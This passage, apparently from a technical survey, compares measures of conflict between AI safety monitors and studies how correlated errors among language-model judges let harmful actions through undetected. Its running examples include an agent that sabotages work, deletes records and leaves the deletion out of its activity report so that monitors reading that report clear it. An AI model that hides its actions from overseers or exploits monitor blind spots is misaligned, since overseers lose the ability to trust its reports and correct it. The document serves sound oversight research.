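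Permissive rules are criticised for the opposite reason, that they leave too much undecided. Jon Williamson argues that they lead to paralysis. The encyclopedia responds that one purpose of imprecise probability is to represent options that the evidence cannot rank, and that a theory which always ranked them would imply knowledge that nobody has. Wide intervals can also support a clear decision. In the prisoners' puzzle, the generalised Bayes rule gives A at most a 50% chance of living and C at least 50%, so A can only gain by swapping places with C. But an automated system has to decide how to handle every action, so a developer can reject the options that are worse under every member of the set of probabilities, then apply the worst-case rule to the rest.

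Adam Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities concerns sequences of choices. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. The expected gain from either bet alone lies between −10 and 15, so a permissive rule allows someone to refuse each one, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, so rational probabilities must be precise. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out that some rules do forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele reply that a rule may legitimately permit both refusals, and that the rule Chandler and the others recommend has counterintuitive results in other cases.

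The problem comes from judging each bet separately, since the pair gains 5 under every member of the set. A monitoring system that decides on each action separately can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent plans to send the same payment instruction to two banks, only one of which will accept it, and the developer does not know which. Each message alone might fail and delay the payment, but sending both ensures that it arrives. A monitoring system could block both messages if it assesses them one at a time, but would let them through if it assesses the whole plan.

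## Measuring conflict and telling it apart from ignorance

A developer who wants to restrict an agent when its monitors conflict needs a number that is high when they contradict each other and low when they merely lack evidence. A number that rose in both cases would trigger the restriction every time a monitor was slow. Rerunning a probe that timed out may supply the missing evidence, but if a probe and a judge contradict each other, rerunning both will probably produce the same contradiction, and someone has to find out which one is wrong.

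Some fields already use conflict as a warning. *Several shades of conflict* (Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah, 2019) points out that in maritime security, inconsistent reports about a ship may reveal that it is faking its identification signal to hide its activities.

### Why κ is a poor measure

The obvious candidate is κ, the mass that Dempster's rule discards. It is zero whenever one of two sources puts everything on "don't know" and the other does not contradict itself outright. It fails when sources spread their belief over several answers. Suppose two monitors each put 0.5 on "harmful" and 0.5 on "safe". Their reports are identical, but the rule still multiplies each monitor's "harmful" by the other's "safe", so κ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With three such monitors, the only products that survive are those in which all three give the same answer. These add up to 2 × 0.125, which leaves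 a κ of 0.75. For *s* monitors the formula is

κ = 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ,

which gives 0.94 for five monitors that agree completely. The problem gets worse with more possible answers. Jiang (2016), in *A correlation coefficient of belief functions*, gives the example of two identical sources that put 0.2 on each of five possibilities, for which κ is 0.8.

*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2017) calls the κ from combining a source with itself the source's auto-conflict, and notes that it never falls as the number of copies grows. A developer who set an alarm at κ = 0.9 could therefore trigger it by adding more undecided monitors. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) separates contradiction within one report from conflict between reports, which κ mixes together.

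A low κ can also be misleading. In *A Measurement for Essential Conflict in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Ma, Zhan and Jiang describe a case that fits the deleted log file. Two monitors each put 0.8 on ordinary work. One puts its remaining 0.2 on a harmless mistake, and the other puts its 0.2 on sabotage. κ is only 0.36, but Dempster's rule gives ordinary work a combined belief of 1 and sabotage 0. In their opposite example, one source splits its belief 0.9 to 0.1 between two possibilities, and the other splits it 0.1 to 0.9. κ is 0.82, but they consider the combined result of 0.5 each reasonable.

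Ma and colleagues therefore look for "essential conflict", which occurs when one source gives some mass to a set that overlaps with nothing the other source supports. This test helps decide whether Dempster's rule is safe to apply, because it finds the cases in which the rule permanently eliminates a possibility. It would make a poor trigger, because two monitors that put 0.9 on opposite answers pass the test even though they plainly contradict each other, however reasonable the fused result is.

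### Distances between reports

In 2006, Weiru Liu proposed using κ together with a second number, the largest difference between the betting probabilities that the two sources give to any set of possibilities:

conflict = ⟨κ, max |BetP₁(A) − BetP₂(A)|⟩.

Two sources conflict only if κ and the difference between their betting probabilities both exceed a threshold ε. The evenly split monitors have a κ of 0.5 but the same betting probabilities, so they are correctly classified as not conflicting. If one monitor is certain of harm and the other is silent, their betting probabilities differ by 0.5 but κ is zero, so they don't conflict either.

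The pair has no natural threshold for conflict. Deng (2014) notes in *Generalized Evidence Theory* that the threshold, ε, is subjective and varies between applications. The pair can also indicate conflict when both sources favour the same answer. If one probe assigns 0.55 to "harmful" and 0.45 to "safe", and another assigns 0.95 and 0.05, then κ is 0.455 and the betting probabilities differ by 0.4. Any threshold below 0.4 would count this as conflict, although both probes give "harmful" the higher probability.

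Daniel, in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount of Uncertainty*, objects to Liu's pair for this reason. Daniel's alternative rescales each source's plausibilities to sum to 1 and counts only the possibilities that one source rates above an even share and the other rates below it. The conflict is half the sum of the differences for those possibilities, or κ if that is smaller. The two probes then have zero conflict. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51, which a threshold of 0.5 would turn into opposite verdicts, have a conflict of only 0.02. But an even share is a strange dividing line when harm is rare. If one monitor puts the chance of harm at 1% and another at 40%, both rate "safe" as more likely and the conflict is zero, even though a developer who blocks everything above 10% would have to choose between them.

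Other researchers drop κ and treat the reports as points in space. Klein (2018), in *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results*, calls Jousselme's distance, published in 2001, the most popular measure of this kind. It lists each source's masses as a vector and computes

d(*m*₁, *m*₂) = √[ ½ (*m*₁ − *m*₂)ᵀ D (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ],

where the matrix D records how similar any two sets are: the number of possibilities they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Identical reports are at distance 0, so the evenly split monitors cause no trouble.

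The distance between a monitor that is certain of harm and one that has timed out is √½, or about 0.71, because the sets "harmful" and "harmful or safe" have a similarity of 1/2. Some complete contradictions get the same value. Jiang considers two sources that are each evenly split between two possibilities, with no possibility in common. For the log file, one monitor might be evenly split between ordinary work and a harmless mistake, and another between sabotage and an outside attacker. They cannot both be right, but their distance is also 0.71, so a developer who saw only the distance could not tell this contradiction from a timeout. With three possibilities each, the distance falls to 0.58, which is lower than for the timeout.

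Jiang replaces the distance with a correlation. Let *c*(*m*₁, *m*₂) be the sum of all products of masses from the two sources, each multiplied by the similarity of the two sets. The conflict is then

1 − *c*(*m*₁, *m*₂) / √[ *c*(*m*₁, *m*₁) × *c*(*m*₂, *m*₂) ].

This measure gives 1 for complete contradictions and 0 for identical reports. It still gives 0.5 when one monitor is certain and the other is silent, because it measures how much two reports differ, and a silent monitor's report differs from a certain one.

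### Martin's measure and its five axioms

Martin starts from five properties that a measure of conflict should have:

- Non-negativity: conflict is never below zero.
- Identity: a report does not conflict with an identical report.
- Symmetry: the order of the two sources makes no difference.
- Normalisation: conflict lies between 0 and 1.
- Inclusion: conflict is zero if, and only if, one report is included in the other.

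One report is included in another, in the strict sense, if every set to which it gives mass lies inside every set to which the other gives mass. When only some of the sets fit, the degree of inclusion is the share of pairs in which the set from one report lies inside the set from the other, taken in whichever direction gives the larger share. The measure is

conflict = (1 − degree of inclusion) × Jousselme's distance.

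The measure handles a silent monitor correctly. Such a monitor puts all its mass on the full list of possibilities, which contains every other set, so the degree of inclusion is 1 and the conflict is 0, whatever the distance.

The weakness is that the degree of inclusion counts sets without weighting them by mass. If one monitor is certain of harm and the other of safety, the conflict is 1. If each moves one millionth of its belief to "don't know", half of the pairs of sets now meet the inclusion test and the conflict drops to 0.5. Martin also offers a "light" version, in which a set has to lie inside only one of the other report's sets. Under that version, a monitor that gives harm 0.99 and one that gives it 0.01 have no conflict at all, because both assign some mass to harm and some to safety.

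Daniel criticises the inclusion axiom as too strong. Suppose one monitor narrows the log deletion down to "ordinary work or harmless mistake" and another to "harmless mistake or sabotage". Both can be right, and together they leave only "harmless mistake". But neither report is included in the other, so the axiom requires some conflict between them, and the formula gives 0.82.

Martin also uses conflict to estimate how reliable each source is when there are no test data. A source's conflict with the others is the average of its conflicts with each of them, and its reliability is

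*r* = (1 − conflictᵏ)¹ᐟᵏ,

where the analyst chooses *k*. Suppose two judges are certain that an action is safe and a probe is certain that it is harmful. With *k* = 2, each judge has a reliability of 0.87 and the probe has a reliability of 0. Discounting then removes the probe's report entirely. This is sensible if the probe is faulty, but if the agent has deceived both judges, it deletes the only correct report.

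### The case for κ

Sébastien Destercke and Thomas Burger proposed a different set of axioms, under which κ is a perfectly good measure. Pichon and colleagues list five properties for independent sources:

- Extreme values: conflict is 0 exactly when the reports do not conflict, and 1 exactly when nothing that one source supports overlaps with anything the other supports.
- Symmetry, as in Martin's list.
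- Imprecision: making a report less precise never increases the conflict.
- Ignorance: a source that knows nothing adds no conflict, so any that remains comes from inconsistency within the other report.
- Refinement: dividing a possibility into finer ones does not change the conflict.

The refinement property rules out Jousselme's distance. If a developer divides "safe" into "ordinary work" and "harmless mistake", the distance between a monitor that assigns all its belief to harm and one that provides no evidence rises from 0.71 to 0.82, although neither monitor's evidence has changed. The difference between their betting probabilities, which Liu's pair uses, also rises, from 0.5 to 0.67.

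Identity is missing from the list, and this is the main dispute between the two sides. Klein treats a mass function as the distribution of a randomly chosen set, which makes κ the probability that two independently chosen sets share no elements. On this reading, a κ of 0.5 for two evenly split monitors makes sense, because if each monitor's evidence points to "harmful" half the time and "safe" half the time, independently of the other's, the two will contradict each other half the time.

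Identity, the requirement that identical outputs count as zero conflict, is better for a trigger, because two monitors that both return 0.5 for a command are equally undecided and don't contradict each other. The argument for κ also depends on the monitors being independent, which they aren't if they are copies of the same probe.

Destercke and Burger's axioms also allow a stricter measure, which Klein calls the degree of strong conflict. It combines the reports without rescaling and subtracts the highest plausibility of any single possibility from 1. This detects inconsistency that κ misses. κ is 0.5 both when one monitor is certain of harm and the other is evenly split, and when both are evenly split. The strong measure is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, where the combined evidence still supports two incompatible answers. This sensitivity also makes it a worse trigger, because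 it gives 0.5 when an evenly split monitor is paired with a silent one.

### Entropy and ensembles

An ensemble usually returns one probability per member, without masses for "don't know". The standard way to measure conflict among its members uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. The conflict score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

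score = H(average of *p*ᵢ) − average of H(*p*ᵢ).

If every member returns 0.5, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the members are both 1 bit, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 0. If half the members return 0.01 and half return 0.99, the average prediction is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the score is about 0.92 bits.

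Unlike κ, the score does not rise when a developer adds more undecided members. Its weakness is that a lone dissenter has little effect on the score in a large ensemble. If one member returns 0.99 and the rest return 0.01, the score is 0.41 bits with ten members but only 0.06 bits with a hundred.

The score also depends on how the developer calibrates the members. In the example of 10,000 actions, monitors trained on evenly weighted data output 0.95 for a flag and 0.05 for a clear, which gives a score of 0.71 bits. After calibration to a 1% rate of harm, the same two reports become 0.161 and 0.0005, and the score falls to 0.08 bits. The disagreement would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.5 bits only before calibration.

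If every member returns 0.5, the ensemble score is 0 whether they found no evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Telling these cases apart requires masses, which are weights assigned to sets of possible answers. *Measuring inconsistency in evidence theory* (Jousselme, 2025) distinguishes imprecision from inconsistency within a single report. Imprecision is the mass-weighted average of log₂ |A|, where |A| is the number of possibilities in set A. One measure of inconsistency, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1983, is the mass-weighted average of −log₂ Pl(A), where Pl(A) is the plausibility of A. On a yes-or-no question, a silent monitor puts all its mass on the set containing both answers, so it has 1 bit of imprecision and no inconsistency. A monitor that puts 0.5 on each answer has no imprecision and 1 bit of inconsistency. A developer can log both numbers for each monitor alongside a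 measure of the conflict between monitors.

Harmanec's measure, which Daniel revives, treats conflict as the rise in uncertainty when Dempster's rule combines two reports. A report's uncertainty is the highest entropy of any probability distribution consistent with it, and the rise is measured from the more certain of the two reports. Contradictory evidence on a yes-or-no question usually leaves the combined result less certain than the more certain report was, while a source that provides no information adds no uncertainty. The measure fails on Zadeh's counterexample because Dempster's rule gives a certain answer there, so uncertainty falls to zero and the measure detects no conflict.

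### The measures compared

The table applies each measure to two monitors answering a yes-or-no question. The last column shows a disputed action from the running example, in which each monitor assigns 18/19 to its verdict and 1/19 to "don't know". For the ensemble score, a silent monitor counts as 0.5, and the probabilities for the disputed action are calibrated to the 1% rate of harm.

Daniel's measure and Liu's pair of numbers come closest to what a trigger needs here, as long as the developer requires both of Liu's numbers to be high. Most of the measures give the disputed action a high value, although only 1% of such actions are harmful, because they measure how strongly the monitors contradict each other, not how likely harm is. They also ignore how often the monitors normally differ. Jensen and colleagues' measure accounts for this, which is why it gave the same dispute only 0.22 bits.

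| Measure | Both certain of harm | Both split 0.5/0.5 | Both silent | One certain, one silent | Certain of opposite answers | Disputed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Strong conflict | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Liu's pair | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.90 and 0.95 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Jiang's correlation measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
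| Martin's measure (strict) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Daniel's measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Harmanec's measure (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.70 |
| Ensemble score (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.08 |

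## What agreement hides when monitors share errors

A measure of conflict cannot detect an error that all the monitors share. If two monitors are certain that a harmful action is safe, all nine of the measures just compared are zero, as they would be if the action were safe. If two classifiers give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a theory on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.

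Counting disagreements therefore lets a developer work out a minimum number of errors without knowing which actions were harmful. In the example of 10,000 actions, the two monitors disagree 950 times, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. Together they make at least 950 errors, so one of them must make at least 475. Each actually makes 500 (5 misses and 495 false alarms), so the minimum is only 5% below the true number. The count of disagreements leaves out the other 50 errors, which come from the 25 actions that both monitors got wrong. If the monitors were identical copies, they would still make 500 errors each but would never disagree, so the minimum would be zero.

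### An alarm that needs no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel uses the same logic to build an alarm for classifiers when nobody has the correct answers. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every classifier must reach on each label, measured as the share of items truly in that category that it labels correctly. A program then goes through every possible count of items truly in each category and checks whether all the classifiers could have met the minimum. If they could not have met it in any of these cases, at least one falls short and the alarm goes off. The simplest version needs only the number of times each classifier gave each label.

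The test case was 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbot replies and choose the first, the second or a tie. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. The authors chose the first reply 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose 8 of the correct answers were ties. GPT-4 chose a tie only 3 times, so it could be right on at most 3 of those 8, which falls short of a 50% standard. The alarm goes off only if there is such a shortfall under all 351 possible ways of dividing the 25 correct answers among the three choices.

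Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would trigger at any accuracy standard above about 46%, which means that some grader must be less than about 46% accurate on some label. Measured against the majority vote of human experts, the lowest accuracy was about 14%, for GPT-4 on ties. The alarm would have been correct, but its 46% limit was far above the lowest accuracy.

The published counts seem to support only a weaker limit than 46%. If the correct answers were 6 first replies, 15 second replies and 4 ties, GPT-4 could have graded 4, 15 and 3 of these correctly, respectively, and the authors 5, 10 and 4. Both graders would then be right at least two-thirds of the time on every label, so the alarm would go off only if the standard were above 67%.

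The method does not show which grader is failing or why. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, although the human experts in MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. The simplest version would miss every error in the running example because each monitor flags 590 actions, and both could be perfect if exactly 590 actions were harmful. To catch these errors, a developer would have to use the paired answers, for which Corrada-Emmanuel also gives equations. No version can detect that classifiers are wrong when they all agree.

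### Twenty harmful actions that both monitors miss

So far, the monitors' errors in the running example have been independent. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful actions are of a kind that neither monitor can detect, perhaps because it was missing from both monitors' training data. On the other 80 harmful actions and all the safe ones, the monitors perform as before.

| Reports | Harmful | Safe | Total |
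|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72.2 | 24.75 | 96.95 |
| They disagree | 7.6 | 940.5 | 948.1 |
| Neither flags | 20.2 | 8,934.75 | 8,954.95 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The number of disagreements falls from 950 to about 948, which nobody would notice. But the number of harmful actions that both monitors clear rises from 0.25 to 20.2, so a developer who blocks every action that either monitor flags now stops 79.8 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 99.75.

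A disputed action is still more likely to be harmful (0.8%) than one that both monitors clear (0.23%), so a reviewer with time for only a few actions should start with the disputed ones. But reviewing all 948 disputed actions would uncover only 7.6 harmful ones and miss the 20.2 that both monitors clear. A reviewer checking undisputed actions at random would have to examine about 440 on average to find one of those.

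The blind spot also lowers each monitor's true detection rate from 95% to 76%. A developer who tested the monitors only on harms outside the blind spot would still measure 95%.

How much harm escapes in this way depends on how often each monitor errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

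P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the blind-spot example, both miss rates are 0.24 and the correlation is about 0.79, which is severe. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among language-model judges on one task. At that correlation and the same miss rates, the monitors would both miss the same 13 or so harmful actions and disagree on about 22, so most of the actions missed by at least one monitor would show up as disagreements.

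### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals and traffic control around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red whenever the two results differed. This comparison could protect trains only from faults that the two programs did not share.

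*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

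The programs were very reliable, with 23 succeeding on more than 99.9% of the cases and six never failing. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The preliminary analysis also found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent shared faults.

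Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers rejected the assumption of independence only for this program, and did not claim that using several versions was useless.

A repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 opening tests. In a million further cases, at least two of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called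 for the smallest circle that encloses them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. Voting almost eliminated errors peculiar to one program and cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419. At least two members of a group shared each remaining failure.

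This experiment covers only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

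### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can also share errors when they answer questions or judge other models. The largest study of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

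*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In a separate test, nine judges scored 39 models and gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. A developer who replaces a monitor with a more capable one may therefore have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors may be harder to find by comparing it with other monitors.

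Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* judges with an average error correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

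effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine model judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had erred independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable reading that most annotators did not choose. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

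More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely improved the results. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to give better judges more weight, the panel recovered at most 11% of the accuracy it had lost through correlation. On three of the four tasks, the best single judge did better than every voting method.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how checking for disagreement can reveal errors in a majority vote. In this benchmark, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%, so some model had given the correct answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the vote was wrong. A developer who reviewed every split vote would find these errors, but would also have to review many questions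 that the majority had answered correctly.

That approach fails when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, but that is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time.

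The correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three monitors each miss half of the harmful actions, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no action that all three miss. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. To know how often a whole set of monitors fails together, a developer has to measure it directly on cases with known answers.

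These studies mostly use exam questions, short judgements and code rather than the actions of an agent that may be trying to hide something, so their correlations are poor estimates of how often two safety monitors would miss the same sabotage. But the errors overlapped across quite different tasks and across models from different companies, which is strong evidence against assuming, without a test, that monitors' errors are independent.

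### Do different companies or different methods help?

Buying monitors from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on five datasets of true and false claims. They trained probes on each model's activations and counted how often two probes accepted the same false claim. With one kind of probe, using models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

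In the formula for joint misses, part of the overlap comes from the monitors' individual error rates, which changing suppliers does not necessarily lower. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared probes with the models' text answers, after adjusting both to accept the same share of claims. Both text answers in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25). These figures compare pairs of probes with pairs of text answers, so they don't show how often a probe and a language-model judge would make the same mistake.

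The researchers found a way to expose some shared errors without labels showing which claims are true. They present each monitor with two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. If two monitors each accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the false one. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both monitors accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases they both accept the true claim as well. The check then proves that they share at least 6 errors.

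The other 4 errors remain hidden because at least one monitor answered consistently, rejecting the true claim and accepting the false one. The check works best on monitors that contradict themselves. On three datasets, it revealed 30–78% of the shared errors in text answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it revealed only 5–39%. A developer could ask monitors whether a command deletes customer data and, separately, whether it leaves all customer data in place. If two monitors answered yes to both questions, the check would reveal a shared error, but it would miss the error if both consistently misunderstood the command.

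### Counting sources instead of votes

A monitor cannot detect what its input leaves out. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records and omits the deletion from its activity report. Ten excellent judges that read only the report will all clear the agent, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one verdict. A much simpler program could find the deletion by comparing the database before and after the task, because it does not rely on the report.

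In the blind-spot example, the developer might add a third monitor with the usual 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. If it reads the same input and has the same blind spot, it will flag only about 0.2 of the 20.2 harmful actions that the first two both cleared. If it reads a separate record in which that kind of harm is visible, and its errors are independent of theirs, it will flag about 19.2 of them. In either case, it will also flag about 447 safe actions that the other two cleared. Reviewers therefore have almost the same amount of extra work, but the monitor with the separate record catches about a hundred times as much missed harm.

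Agreement between two judges is also more informative when each reads a different record, because a single omission is less likely to mislead both. Judges who read the same document may agree only because they interpreted it in the same way. In a test on payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that requiring approval from two separate sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

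Two sources with different file names or formats can still share an origin. If the agent writes both its activity report and the summary that a second judge reads, it can leave the same thing out of both. The developer has to trace where each record comes from and check whether a single error could affect all of them. Even when the records are separate, two judges can share a misunderstanding about what counts as harm, just as programmers at two universities made the same mistake in geometry.

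## How well disagreement predicts failures in AI systems

Models' mistakes overlap heavily but not completely, so only experiments can show how useful disagreement is as a warning. A model's confidence in its own answer is also a warning and is easier to obtain, so measuring disagreement is worth the extra effort only if it adds information that confidence doesn't provide.

Most of these experiments report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

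### Checking an answer with a second model

A model's confidence gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take one model's answer, run it through a second model and measure how improbable the second model finds it. For example, when a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

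surprise = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log p(token) ),

where p is the second model's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5, the score is 2, and if it has a probability of 0.01, the score is 100. The second model doesn't have to write anything, which keeps the check cheap.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with about 0.6 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where surprise scored 0.62 and the first model's uncertainty scored 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better than surprise, with 0.78 compared with 0.75.

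Gorbett and Jana also compared surprise with other warning signs, using only pairs in which one model was clearly more accurate:

| Warning sign | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second model, when asked, doubts the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
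| The first model's answers vary over ten tries | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the second model solve the problem itself worked well for catching wrong answers, but asking it whether the answer was right barely beat guessing. The models were small and gave one-word verdicts, so the result does not carry over directly to a large judge that reasons before it answers. Still, it suggests that a monitor may detect more failures if it independently works out what an agent should have done than if it only reviews what the agent did.

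An AUROC of 0.73 is still weak for safety monitoring. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers would catch only about 22% of wrong ones. If 1% of all answers were wrong, only about 4% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Each monitor in the example of 10,000 actions catches 95% of bad actions at the same 5% false alarm rate.

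The method also fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. Mistral and Qwen were almost equally accurate on trivia, and for this pair surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. But on MMLU, some of the best pairs were equally large models from different families. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiment does not cover a common arrangement in AI safety, where a weaker, trusted model monitors a stronger one.

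### Different models and copies of one model

A developer can also compare complete answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used software to score how similar in meaning any two answers were. They define

- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among one model's own answers;
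- cross-model disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers.

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to other models' answers. Its self-disagreement is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the model looks confident, but its cross-model disagreement is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Hamidieh and colleagues add the two to get a combined score, which is 0.60 here.

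Cross-model disagreement was most useful where self-disagreement was low. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. The difference faded for answers on which models were less consistent.

The researchers let the system decline the questions with the highest scores and measured the errors among the rest. Averaged over different numbers of refusals, cross-model disagreement alone did worse than self-disagreement on seven of ten tasks. The combined score beat both on all ten, using the same total number of sampled answers, though the improvement at any one setting was often small. On HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from several documents, the system declined the most uncertain fifth of questions, and accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the combined score and 66.2% with self-disagreement.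 On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was lower with the combined score (73%) than with self-disagreement (75%).

Results were mixed for two larger models, both now old. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

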